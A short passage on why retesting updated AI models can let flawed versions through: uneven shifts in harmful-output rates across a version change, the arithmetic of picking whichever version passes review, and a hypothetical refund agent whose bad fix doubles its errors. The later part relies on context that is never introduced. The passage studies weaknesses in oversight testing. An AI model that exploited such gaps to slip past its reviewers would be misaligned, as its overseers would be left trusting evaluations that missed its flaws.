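Updating a model changes what the overseer sampled, and the change can be large in one respect and small in another. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, hateful content rose from 11.4 to 38.0 instances per 100,000 replies, while content about self-harm hardly changed. Retesting each version and releasing the one that passes can still let a flawed model through. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random reviews, but if developers try 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%.

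A repair can undo earlier evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that people become confident in a fix by running the system for a long time afterwards without a failure. Suppose a programmer at the shop tries to remove the refund agent's faulty clause but deletes only the words "and S". The agent will now pay every large request and be wrong in six of the sixteen cases instead of three, but the four small, unreferred requests will still pass.
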